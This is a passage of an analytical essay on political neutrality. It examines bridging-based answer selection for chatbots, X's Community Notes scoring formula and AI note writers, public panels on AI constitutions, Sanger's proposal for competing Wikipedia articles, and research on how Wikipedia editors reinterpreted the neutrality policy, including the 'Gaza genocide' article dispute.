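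The balanced answer scored 0.68 with the conservative side and 0.69 with the liberal side. Answers written for one side scored about 0.75 with that side and under 0.5 with the other, so on average an answer scored only a little lower with people when it also made their opponents' case. The balanced answer won under the maximum equal approval rule on 12 of the 20 issues. GPT's ordinary answers scored 0.60 with conservatives and 0.72 with liberals, which fits the left slant that the Washington Post found in ChatGPT. Grok's scored almost the same with both sides, 0.60 and 0.61, but on 19 of the 20 issues some other answer did better with one side and no worse with the other.

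Balanced answers did much worse on some issues than on average. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. Participants were also rating answers to other people's questions, and people may like a balanced answer less when it responds to an angry question of their own.

### Community Notes, where usual opponents have to agree

X was using a related rule before Stray proposed his. In its Community Notes programme, users write short corrections to misleading posts, and other users rate the corrections. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful.

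Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, who built the system when X was still called Twitter, published the formula. It predicts how each rater will rate each note:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, iᵤ is how generous this rater is, and iₙ is how helpful this note is regardless of the rater's viewpoint. The last term accounts for viewpoint. It multiplies the rater's position, f, on a line that runs through zero by the note's position on the same line, so it is positive when the two are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. Nobody labels raters as left or right. The system estimates the positions, along with the other numbers, by finding the values that best reproduce the ratings.

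In an invented example, a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, μ is 0.5, and equally generous raters sit at +1 and −1. A note gets 900 ratings from the +1 side, all helpful, and 100 from the −1 side, all unhelpful. Placing the note at +0.5 fits every rating exactly, since 0.5 + 0.5 is 1 for the +1 side and 0.5 − 0.5 is 0 for the −1 side. The formula therefore leaves iₙ at zero, even though 90 per cent of raters found the note helpful.

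Raters on each side give the second note an average of 0.95. Viewpoint cannot explain these ratings, because the two sides react alike, so iₙ has to rise to about 0.45. In 2022 a note needed 0.40 to appear, so X would have shown the second note and not the first. The designers also penalised high values of iₙ five times as heavily as extreme positions. The formula therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as it can, and only the rest to a note's general helpfulness.

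Under Twitter's earlier rule, a note needed 84% helpful ratings, and the partisan note would have passed. In Twitter's survey of its users, notes chosen by the formula made people 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old rule. Republicans found the formula's notes about ten percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats about three. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes and their contributors before and after the change and found that polarization fell. That result depends on the algorithm's own estimates of where people and notes stand, so an outside measure would be stronger evidence.

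Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, found that X had published only 10.85% of 2.33 million notes with at least five ratings. The share was 27.2% for notes about scams, 6.7% for immigration and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza. Agreement between opponents was therefore rarest on the contested subjects where readers might most want a note. X can leave a post without a note, but a chatbot asked about immigration has to reply somehow, and under Stray's rule it would give the best answer available, however low the approval. Stray supposes that the best answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win approval from only 20% of each side.

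Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, which people still rate. The Community Notes staff, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes shown per day had risen by 86% a year later. Their own AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of those that X showed, while using 22% of the ratings. It drafts several notes, uses models trained on past ratings to predict which ones people will accept, and deletes notes that get poor early ratings. On 42% of the posts that had a published note, no human had proposed one. An academic AI writer, which Li and Bakker (2026) tested in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, had 13.07% of its notes rated helpful, a higher rate than 84.7% of human writers had.

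Another use of AI, which X began in February 2026, has been less successful. Grok drafts notes and rewrites them in response to users' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that the rewriting improved the notes, but only 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people. Half of the Grok notes attracted five raters or fewer, and most people who rated a first version did not come back to rate the second.

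AI can evidently write more notes than people of differing views are willing to judge. To test every answer this way, a chatbot would need far more judges than X has, or a model that predicts their verdicts. Stray suggests building such a model, and X's AI writer already relies on something similar.

### Public panels on the rules

A developer could instead ask the public to approve its rules, which takes far fewer judgements. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans how an AI system should behave. Participants proposed statements and voted on one another's through Polis, an online tool that groups voters by how they vote and looks for statements that every group supports. Anthropic turned the widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a small version of Claude on it.

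About half of the public's constitution matched the one Anthropic's staff had written, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and impartiality. The model trained on it showed less social bias on a standard test than the model trained on the staff's version, though their political leanings were much the same. The public's constitution left out statements that split the groups, including rival statements on whether the common good or individual liberty should come first. The method identified rules that people already agreed on and did not help Anthropic with that dispute.

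The same year, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of collecting public views on how its models should behave. Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss principles for chatbots. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge sample answers on sensitive subjects, and compared their choices with its Model Spec. The participants mostly agreed with the document. OpenAI changed some passages where they disagreed and rejected other changes.

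The companies paid for these exercises and kept the right to ignore them.

### Several accounts instead of one

Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger thinks that people with very different outlooks cannot agree on one text, even when they sincerely try. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, he complains that the present neutrality rule lets articles take sides in live controversies. His *Enable competing articles* proposes that Wikipedia allow several articles on the same subject. A business partner of Jimmy Wales suggested this when they were planning Nupedia, Wikipedia's predecessor, but Sanger, then editor-in-chief, refused because there were too few writers. He believes that reason stopped applying long ago.

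Each article would begin by stating its framework: its audience and intellectual tradition, the accepted sources, and the range of opinions considered respectable. Sanger's examples include a Catholic framework, a Sunni one, one for American schools and a modern Chinese one. Whoever starts an article would decide who may edit it. The article would stay hidden as a draft until it passed an objective test, perhaps two sources, three contributors and a minimum score from a diverse body of raters or from an AI system. Ratings would then help decide the order in which readers see rival articles. Every article would still have to attribute disputed views to the people who hold them and leave some room for other views.

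Under this system, Ana could write her own article on the dam under a framework that accepts local testimony, without having to persuade Ben, who could keep his. To illustrate what readers might gain, Sanger cites an Indian acquaintance who told him that Wikipedia's article on Chennai is good in many respects but treats the arrival of the British East India Company as the city's beginning. The facts in such an article may all be right even if their selection suits one group of readers. Sanger also expects some protection from bribery, since paying for one favourable article would not change the competing ones.

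Fisher, Appel and colleagues, writing about AI in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, also conclude that no single account can be fully neutral. They argue that a moderate answer is itself a political position and that silence favours whichever side is already stronger. But neutrality comes in degrees, and they describe eight ways to get closer to it in one answer, in one system, or across all the systems people use.

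| Level | Technique | What the user gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | No answer | Withholds information people may need |
| One answer | Avoidance | A related fact in place of an answer | Can confuse, or hint at a view |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | All the reasonable views | Long, and can flatter weak views |
| One answer | Output transparency | A slanted answer with a label | The slant can still do harm |
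| One system | Uniform neutrality | The same treatment whoever asks | No tailoring, and the answer may still lean |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | An answer that shares the user's slant | Reinforces what the user already thinks |
| One system | System transparency | A published account of the system's slant | The slant can still influence users |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | A choice of systems with different slants | Users must know the slants and may get contradictory answers |

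Stray's rule is a way to choose among pluralist answers. Sanger's proposal resembles neutrality through diversity within a single encyclopedia. Some of the techniques are incompatible; for example, a system that mirrors each user's politics cannot also treat all users alike.

Fisher and colleagues checked which techniques models were already using. GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3% of questions about political opinions, while R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side on about 21%. GPT-4o also classified the answers, and human checkers agreed with it only 75% of the time. The summary in Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) calls for more research into which of these techniques users value.

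### Who decides what the sides are

Stray's rule needs a list of sides before anyone can run the survey. For each of the 20 issues, his team chose a standard polling question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and took its two answers as the sides. Sorting everyone into liberals and conservatives would have fitted badly, because participants' views on the death penalty and labour unions had little to do with that divide. For wider use, the researchers suggest a statistical method that guarantees representation to any like-minded group above a certain size, which would be a quarter of the population if there were four sides.

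That rule is clear, but its result depends on whom the pollster surveys. On Kashmir, surveys of Indians, of Pakistanis and of the whole world would identify different sides. Some contested content has no sides to survey. Few people outside the valley have an opinion on whether Ana's dam killed 41 people or 110. The disagreement is between an inquiry and a historian, and a poll would mostly collect guesses.

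Community Notes infers the sides from the ratings, but its designers chose to have the formula measure only one kind of disagreement. When Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the formula with a second line, they found another divide, which they interpret as trust in institutions. It matters most for notes on vaccines and on Ukraine. Among heavily rated notes that barely split left from right, X published 71.5% of those that divided raters least along the second line and 11.7% of those that divided them most. The one-line formula just scores the most divisive of these notes as less helpful. Adding a line would not by itself get them published, because their helpfulness scores stay low, but it would show X what people were disagreeing about.

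Sanger lets anyone declare a framework, so nobody has to be recognized as a side. But somebody must still choose the raters or the AI system that will keep out what he calls "truly crankish, idiosyncratic stuff". Fisher and colleagues have the same problem with the word "reasonable", which they admit is contentious. If neutrality comes from a diversity of systems, the sides are in practice those who can afford to build one.

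### When one side is wrong

In a hypothetical survey of parents, a plain statement that vaccines do not cause autism gets approval from 90% of those who accept this and 15% of those who think vaccines do cause it. A vaguer answer, that studies have found no link but many parents still have questions, gets 60% and 45%. Stray's rule picks the vaguer answer, and would do so however strong the evidence was.

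Stray replies that people who care about accuracy will withhold approval from a misleading answer, which pushes the result back towards the evidence. The wording of his survey question should help too. A parent who believes in the link might accept that an answer describes this belief fairly, even though it also says that the evidence is against it. If most people can make that distinction, the rule need not make answers less accurate.

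The 2026 study gives some reason to doubt that they can. Its participants also rated how biased and fair each answer was and whether it included their view, and these ratings closely tracked their approval. One participant who disliked a balanced answer on school vouchers wrote of the other side, "they are wrong". However, the study deliberately left out purely factual disputes, and its authors treat the effect on accuracy as an open question.

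Community Notes, where a note needs approval from people who usually disagree, offers some indirect evidence. Miller and colleagues cite a study in the medical journal JAMA that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. The approval requirement does not seem to let much falsehood through, but it also holds back many notes, since X published only 9.0% of those on COVID-19 and vaccines.

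Under Sanger's proposal, the side that is wrong can have its own article. On global warming, his "strict neutrality" article would give activists and sceptics roughly equal attention and would not say whether the planet had warmed, so readers would have to work that out from the arguments. The modern Chinese framework would rely on official state publications and treat liberal democratic criticism as foreign or peripheral. Its article on the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings could therefore rest largely on the word of the government that ordered them. A label at the top would warn readers, but that may not be enough, because Fisher and colleagues cite research in which slanted models influenced even people who knew about the slant.

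### Whether readers would meet more than one account

Stray's approach has a clear advantage here because readers get the opposing view in the same answer, whereas rival accounts depend on readers to seek them out. Sanger would offer several articles when a reader searches or follows a link, and would ideally let users set preferences. Someone who sets a preference for the Catholic framework will mostly read Catholic articles.

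Fewer people may open any article if Wales is right that readers will leave the reading to AI agents. An agent could easily read all five articles on a subject, which few people would do. It would then have to blend them into one answer, following the developer's rules.

Convovo's test of Grok and GPT found that some diversity already exists across systems, but a voter who uses only one of them mostly gets one party's candidates. Stray objects that a market of partisan models directs people into "congenial filter bubbles". He adds that no company can work out the right position on every dispute in every country in advance, so the default answer still matters. He cites research by Emillie de Keulenaar, who found that language models give different answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to depending on whether people ask in Armenian or Azerbaijani. Someone who asks in one language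 gets no sign that the other answer exists.

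## Does a written neutrality rule settle what is neutral?

Every proposal so far relies on a written rule. OpenAI has its Model Spec, Stray has a formula, and even Sanger's rival articles would have to attribute disputed views to the people who hold them. It matters little who applies a rule if its wording settles the hard cases, but if the wording leaves them open, the people who interpret the rule decide them. In that case, the public learns fairly little about how a developer's chatbot will answer from reading its published rules, even if they are excellent.

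English Wikipedia is a good place to check because its editors made neutrality their first written policy in February 2001 and have archived almost every argument about it since. Sanger, who drafted the rule, thinks today's editors have abandoned it, while many of them think they apply it better than he did.

### How one rule produced different articles

Steinsson, whose study appeared in the American Political Science Review, chose 63 articles on subjects that people have associated with pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism. They range over health, climate, race, abortion, religion and international relations. For each one he read the lead, which is the summary at the top, as it stood at the end of each year up to 2020. He then placed it in one of five categories, according to how it treated the fringe view, meaning the view that mainstream experts reject:

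1. The lead presents the fringe view as normal, without criticism.
2. It describes a live dispute, in which A says X and B says Y.
3. It stresses the expertise of the critics ("some scientists say") but lets the other side rebut them.
4. It makes clear that the critics are the overwhelming majority ("scientific consensus") and still gives the other side some space.
5. It states the critics' position as fact in Wikipedia's own voice, that is, without attributing it to anyone, and gives the other side no space.

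The early article on homeopathy reported what advocates and critics said. By 2020 its first line called homeopathy "a pseudoscientific system of alternative medicine". Other old articles changed in a similar way, while newer ones tended to start near the bottom of the list. None of the 63 articles became friendlier to the fringe view.

A disputed change on Wikipedia normally fails unless it wins consensus, so this needs explaining. Steinsson read the talk pages of the 63 articles, the noticeboards, the Arbitration Committee's rulings and the editing histories of the people involved, and found a four-step process.

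Wikipedia's neutrality rule was ambiguous at first. Editors who agreed that articles should be neutral could still disagree about whether an article on homeopathy should present two sides or state what the best studies had found.

Editors then fought over the ambiguity article by article, and two fairly stable camps formed. The camp Steinsson calls anti-fringe wanted to use only strong sources and state their findings in Wikipedia's own voice. The camp he calls pro-fringe wanted a wider range of sources, with every claim attributed to its source. Its members argued, among other things, that academics and the big newspapers were themselves biased.

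The third step was a run of early victories for the anti-fringe camp. The Arbitration Committee ruled on climate change in 2005 and on pseudoscience in 2006. It punished conduct, mainly edit warring, but most of the prolific editors it punished were pro-fringe. Between 2005 and 2008, a fairly small group of experienced editors, many of them anti-fringe, wrote guidelines on reliable sources, fringe theories and medical sources, though anyone could have taken part. The guidelines explained how to apply the neutrality rule, and they proved useful in disputes those editors were having elsewhere.

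Finally, the advantage was self-reinforcing. Suppose four editors want to call homeopathy a pseudoscience and a fifth does not. If each of the four reverses the fifth editor's edit once in a day, he has to make four reversals to keep his version, and more than three can get him blocked. The four have made only one reversal each. Experienced editors also know the rules better, and are more likely to become administrators and to take part when the community discusses sanctions.

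The losing camp's position got worse as its members left. Steinsson notes that a change usually needs about two-thirds of the votes from people who show that they know the rules. In an invented vote, a proposal for a stricter reading fails with 60 editors in favour and 40 against. If 15 of the opponents leave Wikipedia and everyone else votes the same way a few years later, the proposal passes by 60 to 25.

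Some editors who lost these disputes kept editing against consensus until administrators banned them. Others retired or edited less, often complaining on their user pages of a cabal. A third group adapted to the interpretation of the rule they had opposed, and so helped to entrench it. For example, when the New York Times criticised a left-leaning politician, they insisted on putting the criticism in Wikipedia's own voice.

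To see whether this happened beyond the 63 articles, Steinsson sampled hotly contested votes on fringe subjects and followed the voters afterwards. Pro-fringe voters left, or lost the right to edit, at a higher rate than anti-fringe voters. Many of the pro-fringe voters who disappeared had been prolific editors, while many of the anti-fringe voters who did so had never edited much.

Steinsson considers other explanations. Donald Trump's election and the Brexit referendum in 2016 cannot have started the shift, which began well before them. Newcomers with different ideas probably did not cause it either, because Wikipedia's rules are so complicated that new editors mostly adapt or leave. The explanation that is hardest to rule out is that the sources changed and the articles followed them. He answers that the sources did not all move in one direction, and that editors downgraded the outlets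 that went on promoting fringe views. But because editors were judging the outlets, it is hard to separate what the sources did from what the editors did with them.

The evidence for the mechanism is unusually good, because nearly every edit and comment is public. But it does not prove that the articles would have stayed as they were if the losing editors had remained. The Croatian edition offers some support for the mechanism, since it had the same core rules and moved in the opposite direction. The study's sample is a larger limit. Steinsson picked subjects with a recognised fringe and decided in advance which side it was, so we can infer little from his results about articles like the one on Ana's dam, where each number has a respectable source.

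### More reliable, or no longer neutral?

Steinsson concludes that Wikipedia went from a dubious source to an increasingly reliable one. Sanger largely agrees about what happened but concludes that Wikipedia gave up neutrality. Steinsson cites Sanger's disavowal as evidence that the founders did not plan the change. Wales was more relaxed, and said in 2006 that neutrality is a term of art and "a community fills it with meaning over time".

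Under Sanger's last draft of the policy, from January 2002, an article was not to "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". Under today's policy, articles should present the significant views in reliable sources, in proportion, and should not give minority views equal validity. Sanger reads this as permission to take sides. His reading goes a little too far, since the policy still commits Wikipedia to "describe disputes, but not engage in them", as quoted in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper. The policy contains both instructions, and editors choose which one fits each case.

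Sanger's better argument is about scope. A text can be neutral only among some set of views. An encyclopedia of American politics can take a right to own guns for granted and argue neutrally about its limits, but the same sentences would look partisan in an encyclopedia of British politics. On Wikipedia, the words "significant" and "reliable" set the scope, and he says editors have drawn it around one outlook, which he calls globalist, academic, secular and progressive. When everyone within that scope agrees on a view, an article states it as fact, even if a large part of humanity disagrees.

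One of his examples is the article on Yahweh, which describes the God of the Bible as an ancient Semitic deity of weather and war. Secular scholars of religion reach that conclusion, but the article leaves out religious scholars who know the same texts and disagree. He also complains that Wikipedia's articles on Trump state in its own voice that Trump made many false statements, though Trump and many of his supporters would deny it. The two cases differ because a historian can check many of a politician's statements but not whether God exists.

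Sanger wants to keep cranks out of both Wikipedia's articles and his rival articles. He accepts some limit, and his dispute with the editors he criticises is about where it should be and who should set it. His own 2002 wording settles neither question.

Steinsson's five categories measure how firmly a lead rejects the fringe view, not whether it is accurate. On homeopathy, a firmer rejection is also more accurate, because the evidence against it is strong. On politics, that may not be true. It is hard to check because the anti-fringe camp was also the more liberal one, so its victories changed both the medical and the political articles. The study is good evidence that Wikipedia improved on medicine and science, and weaker evidence that it improved on American politics.

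The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 shows how the stricter reading can go wrong even on science. According to Sanger, who cites a 2021 report by CNET, editors for some time either kept the theory of a laboratory leak out of articles or labelled it a conspiracy theory. American intelligence agencies have since disagreed with one another about the theory. An animal origin may still be the likelier explanation, but editors used to treating one side of a scientific dispute as fringe did so here before the evidence justified it.

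### From wording to sources

Under the early reading of the rule, an editor who disliked a claim could add a rival claim and attribute it. Under the later one, the result depends on which sources count as reliable. In Steinsson's example, the New York Times calls a theory a conspiracy theory and the New York Post does not. If both papers count, the article reports a disagreement, but if only the Times counts, Wikipedia calls it a conspiracy theory in its own voice. So an editor who gets a newspaper downgraded can change the wording of hundreds of articles without arguing about any of them.

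Editors make these decisions mostly on the reliable sources noticeboard, which they set up in 2007. Someone asks about an outlet, others bring examples of its errors and corrections, and if the same outlet keeps coming up, somebody may open a request for comment. The community keeps a summary of the results, with roughly five grades:

| Grade | What it means for an editor |
|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Can support statements on most subjects |
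| Reliable in one field | Can support statements in that field |
| No consensus | Editors argue each use separately |
| Generally unreliable | Editors should normally avoid it |
| Deprecated | Editors generally may not use it |

The last grade dates from 2017, when editors voted to stop using the Daily Mail, a British tabloid, for statements of fact. They deprecated 38 more sources over the next four years. Earlier attempts to ban such sources had failed, and Steinsson argues that the later ones succeeded because many of the editors who had blocked the bans had left.

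Editors can limit a grade to particular topics. In June 2024, they judged the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They still accept it, roughly speaking, on antisemitism where Israel and Zionism are not involved. The League called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimise it.

Critics say bias enters Wikipedia through the list. Rindsberg (2024), in *How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda*, calls it "overwhelmingly left-leaning" and argues that editors present one political side's news articles as neutral fact. Sanger argues more generally that people with different worldviews disagree about which sources are reliable, so an encyclopedia that decides this first also decides much else.

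A defender of the list would say that it ranks outlets by their record of errors and corrections, and that some political movements have built less careful media. Even if that is true, the editors' politics could also influence the borderline grades, and the list would look the same whichever cause made it lean left. To separate the two causes, someone would have to compare the error rates of left-wing and right-wing outlets with the same grade. If editors are biased against right-wing outlets, those outlets should be more accurate than left-wing ones with the same grade.

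In 2026 Sanger proposed a group on Wikipedia called WikiProject Intellectual Diversity, to change how the rules treat different viewpoints, religions, parties and nationalities. He asked his roughly 90,000 followers on X to support it, which Wikipedia treats as misconduct. Bri, Smallbones and colleagues (2026) report in *An exclusive club* that the community banned him on 22 June. The administrator who closed the discussion found clear agreement that he had canvassed off the site and was not there to build the encyclopedia. Many editors also feared that he was encouraging people to expose editors' identities. Some had suggested a milder penalty, such as keeping him out of policy discussions, but it did not win enough support.

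Ban discussions should stay open for at least 72 hours, but 404 Media reported that Sanger's ban came before the deadline, lapsed briefly and then returned. The New York Post's editorial board took the affair as proof that fanatical factions run Wikipedia. Britta Gustafson, who has edited the site since its first months, disagreed in Techdirt. She thought Sanger's draft project was allowed but his way of recruiting for it was not. She also thought the existing rules permit balanced articles on controversial subjects, though writing them takes a lot of research and patience.

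She may well be right about the conduct. The ban is also a clear example of the first way editors leave in Steinsson's study, in which a member of the losing camp keeps fighting, breaks a rule and is forced out. Editors can apply every conduct rule fairly and still end up with fewer people who favour the losing interpretation.

### The "Gaza genocide" article

In July 2024, after two months of debate, editors renamed an article about allegations of genocide in Gaza to "Gaza genocide". The article's first sentence later stated as fact that Israel was intentionally and systematically destroying the Palestinian people.

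Wales objected in November 2025, telling CNN that the article was "one of the worst Wikipedia entries I've seen in a long time" (Wilmot, 2026, *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*). On the talk page, he proposed that the article instead report that some governments, non-governmental organisations and legal bodies had called Israel's actions genocide and others had rejected the term. An administrator had locked the article because of an edit war. Al Jazeera's *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the ‘Gaza genocide’ page?* (2025) at first reported that Wales had locked it, then corrected this.

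Wales has no more authority over an article than any other editor, and the others told him so. They had spent a great deal of time weighing the evidence, while he offered a conclusion with little argument for it. "Show your homework and argue your position," one wrote. Another, quoted in NationofChange's *Wikipedia founders face backlash over push to rewrite 'Gaza genocide' entry* (2025), called his statement "patronising".

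Both sides relied on the same policy. Wales said the article stated a highly contested claim as fact, and his opponents thought his wording presented a fact as opinion. His opponents could cite a United Nations commission of inquiry, the International Association of Genocide Scholars, several human rights organisations and a growing number of specialists in genocide and international law. The Israeli government, some other governments and a smaller number of scholars disagreed. The International Court of Justice, which is hearing South Africa's case against Israel, has not ruled on whether Israel has committed genocide.

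So the dispute was over whose disagreement makes a claim contested. Wales's sentence listed governments alongside legal bodies. His opponents gave most weight to people who study genocide, and little to governments involved in the conflict or allied with a party to it. The neutrality rule refers to significant views in reliable sources but doesn't specify whether a foreign ministry is a reliable source on its ally's conduct.

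Wales told GZERO Media (2025) that, in his view, Wikipedia would need "nearly unanimity within the community" to take a side. That threshold would protect readers from the views of a bare majority of editors, but it would also let a determined minority stop Wikipedia from stating a fact in its own voice. He did not say how the community should tell a serious minority from a stubborn one.

In December, after Sanger had sided with Wales, the Council on American-Islamic Relations and other organisations asked the Wikimedia Foundation's board to reject the founders' intervention. Their letter, CAIR's *Denial of Gaza Genocide by Wikipedia Founders* (2025), accused both men of trying to overrule the editors and warned that the same "both sides" approach could legitimise denial of the Holocaust and the Armenian genocide, or the belief that the Earth is flat.

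Two of those comparisons are weak, because almost no historian or government denies the Holocaust and no scientist disputes the shape of the Earth. Wales's near-unanimity test would let Wikipedia state both as fact. The Armenian genocide is a harder case for him. Historians of genocide overwhelmingly accept the term, while Turkey rejects it and many governments avoid it. If governments' positions count, Wikipedia would have to describe the Armenian genocide as a disputed characterisation. If they don't, Wales loses much of his evidence that the claim about Gaza is contested, though he would still have the dissenting scholars and the lack of a court ruling.

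Wikipedia kept the wording he objected to. Heller's *Wikipedia's Israel page now unequivocally states Jewish state is 'committing genocide'*, in the Jerusalem Post, reports that on 11 December 2025 an editor added to the main article on Israel a statement that the country is committing genocide, and that it stayed there despite a long discussion. A year after the dispute, the "Gaza genocide" article still opens by stating the genocide as fact. Israel's denial comes several paragraphs later, along with a mention of the academics and countries that dispute the description.

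The outcome is reassuring in one respect, since a famous founder could not change an article by complaining about it on television. But Wales had also told the editors that neutrality is "non-negotiable" and that their consensus cannot override it, as Israel National News reported. He was right about the policy, but it made no difference, because the editors thought they were applying neutrality and only a consensus of editors could overrule them.

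### A standard for every language

Other Wikipedias often have no written neutrality policy. In March 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation set up a working group to look for a common neutrality standard across the then 342 language editions, according to University of Technology Sydney's *Wikipedia is built on a “neutral point of view”* (2025). Wales said he had been leading the group. Going by the count of Johnson and colleagues, nearly two-thirds of the editions had no page for the rule.

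The resulting standard is short. *A global standard for Neutral Point of View*, Risker's June 2026 article in The Signpost, presents it as something a small Wikipedia could translate and adopt if it lacks the time or experience to write its own. Under the proposal, articles should be impartial and objective, reflect the range of knowledge in reliable published sources, and summarise the information and points of view in those sources. The standard is not negotiable, and neither editor consensus nor any other policy can supersede it. Risker told English Wikipedia editors that they would not have to do anything, because their policy already contains all of this and much more.

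The proposal contains no explanation of what makes a source reliable. It also omits the word "proportionately", so editors of a small Wikipedia would learn from it to include a range of views but not how much space to give each. Both sides of the Gaza dispute could have agreed to it. ToBeFree, an experienced editor, called it "ironic but mostly symbolic" that a policy is declared exempt from consensus but relies on consensus to be applied, and doubted that it would fix whatever had led people to want it.

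That seems too harsh for a very small Wikipedia, where a written principle may help a lone editor object to propaganda. The discussion was due to close on 15 July 2026, but nobody appears to have announced a result by early December.

Rewriting the older policies would be harder still. Lodewijk, a Dutch Wikipedian since 2005, writes in the same issue of The Signpost as Bri and colleagues that communities can often add rules for new problems but find it very hard to rethink existing ones. This fits Steinsson's history, in which editors kept the principle of neutrality but changed what it meant by adding guidelines and winning arguments.

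An experiment with language models comes close to testing a written rule without the people who usually interpret it. In *Seeing Like an AI*, researchers gave models Wikipedia's neutrality policy and asked them to identify edits that broke it. The models were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some saw bias too often and others not often enough, so the same policy did not lead them to the same standard. When asked to rewrite biased passages, the models removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but they also made many other changes.

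These were old models, including GPT-4, and current ones would probably do better. The result about readers may last longer. Paid raters from outside Wikipedia judged the models' versions more neutral than the editors' versions 70% of the time. The models over-edited by the editors' standard but did the better job by the standard of ordinary readers.

### Neutral editing and neutral content

Wikipedians often say the rule requires neutral editing but does not promise neutral content. Editors must not add their own slant, and must report what is in reliable sources even when those sources are one-sided. If every serious history of Ana's dam harshly blames the engineers, the article should too, and an editor who softened the blame to seem fair would be breaking the rule.

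This changes what counts as evidence of bias. A researcher who finds that articles about one party use more negative words than articles about another has found a slant in the text. To show that editors broke the neutrality rule, the researcher would also have to show that reliable sources were less negative about the first party. Johnson and colleagues wrote their guidance partly because outside researchers had nothing like the tutorials, list of common questions and noticeboards that help editors apply the rule.

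Some academics disliked the Foundation's guidance. According to the University of Technology Sydney, the Foundation had previously advised researchers only on matters such as privacy and ethics. A critic in the Institute of Network Cultures' *How to Study Wikipedia's Neutrality* (2025) accepts that Wikipedia falls short of neutrality, but objects that an institution so sure of its own virtue should tell the people who hold it to account "what the limits of that accounting should be".

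The Foundation's side makes a good point about method, because a study that ignores the definition of neutrality Wikipedia's editors work under will misdescribe what they are doing. But outsiders don't have to accept that definition as the right one. OpenAI and Anthropic are in a similar position when they define political bias, test themselves for it and publish the score.

The choice of sources is a weak point in this distinction. Editors grade newspapers, so the grading is part of editing and has to be neutral too. If it isn't, the article will be biased even if every later step follows the rule perfectly. Researchers could measure the two stages separately by comparing articles with the sources that editors accept, and then comparing those sources with equally accurate ones that editors reject. An article can reflect its accepted sources fairly even when the selection of those sources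 was biased, and Sanger thinks this is true of most of Wikipedia.

### Neutral between sources, or between readers

Nearly all scientific bodies that have reviewed the evidence on genetically modified food conclude that the approved varieties are as safe to eat as ordinary crops. Suppose half the readers in a country do not believe this, and one of them asks a chatbot whether the food is safe.

A service that is neutral between sources, as Wikipedia now tries to be, answers yes, then describes the doubts and why specialists reject them. A service that is neutral between readers could follow Sanger's 2002 rule and present both cases without a verdict, or follow Stray's and look for an answer that believers and doubters approve of equally.

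The first answer has several advantages. It tells the person what they wanted to know, and the evidence for it is about as conclusive as evidence gets. Anyone can check it against the reviews, and it doesn't change when public opinion does. Under a reader-based rule, the food might be described as safe in a country where 5% of people have doubts and as an open question in a neighbouring country where more people do, although people in both countries eat the same maize.

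But half the readers may decide that the service has taken their opponents' side and stop using it. A correct answer doesn't help people who have left, and their departure could change the service much as the departure of editors changed Wikipedia, since those who remain will complain less about the next firm answer. Specialists are also sometimes wrong, or agree partly because dissenters have gone elsewhere, and a service that follows them will confidently repeat their mistakes. A developer could measure how many readers a blunt answer drives away, which would be worth knowing before giving up accuracy to keep them.

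The choice is often less stark, because people have mixed two questions together. Some opponents of genetically modified food may accept that it is safe but object to the seed companies or want labels on the packet. Scientific reviews cannot settle whether shops should have to label it. A chatbot could state the safety finding flatly and treat labelling as a question on which reasonable people differ.

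The word genocide is harder to separate into fact and judgment. Editors can look to sources for how many people have died in Gaza and what Israeli officials have said. But calling this genocide is partly a legal finding and partly a condemnation, and people who use the word usually mean both. An editor who wants to separate the two has to decide which part belongs to specialists, and some other editors will object to the split.

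## How well do Wikipedia's procedures settle disputes?

Editors on both sides of the "Gaza genocide" argument quoted the same neutrality policy, so the policy could not settle it and the outcome depended on Wikipedia's procedures. Those procedures are best judged by how often they reach a decision, how long they take, and whether the losers accept the result. Evidence on these points is limited, even though Wikipedia archives nearly everything. The best of it concerns requests for comment, in which editors ask the wider community to help with a dispute.

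### A third of requests for comment end without a decision

The main study, which Jane Im presented with three co-authors in 2018, covered 7,316 requests that editors of English Wikipedia opened between 2011 and 2017. The researchers could work out how 7,087 of them ended. One co-author, Amy Zhang, later set out the full results in her doctoral thesis, *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion* (Zhang, 2019).

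| How the request ended | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An uninvolved editor wrote a formal decision | 4,086 | 57.65% |
| Someone withdrew it or ended it informally | 672 | 9.48% |
| The discussion stopped and nobody decided | 2,329 | 32.86% |

42% of requests never got a formal decision, and in most of those cases people stopped talking. After 30 days without activity, a bot took the request off the lists.

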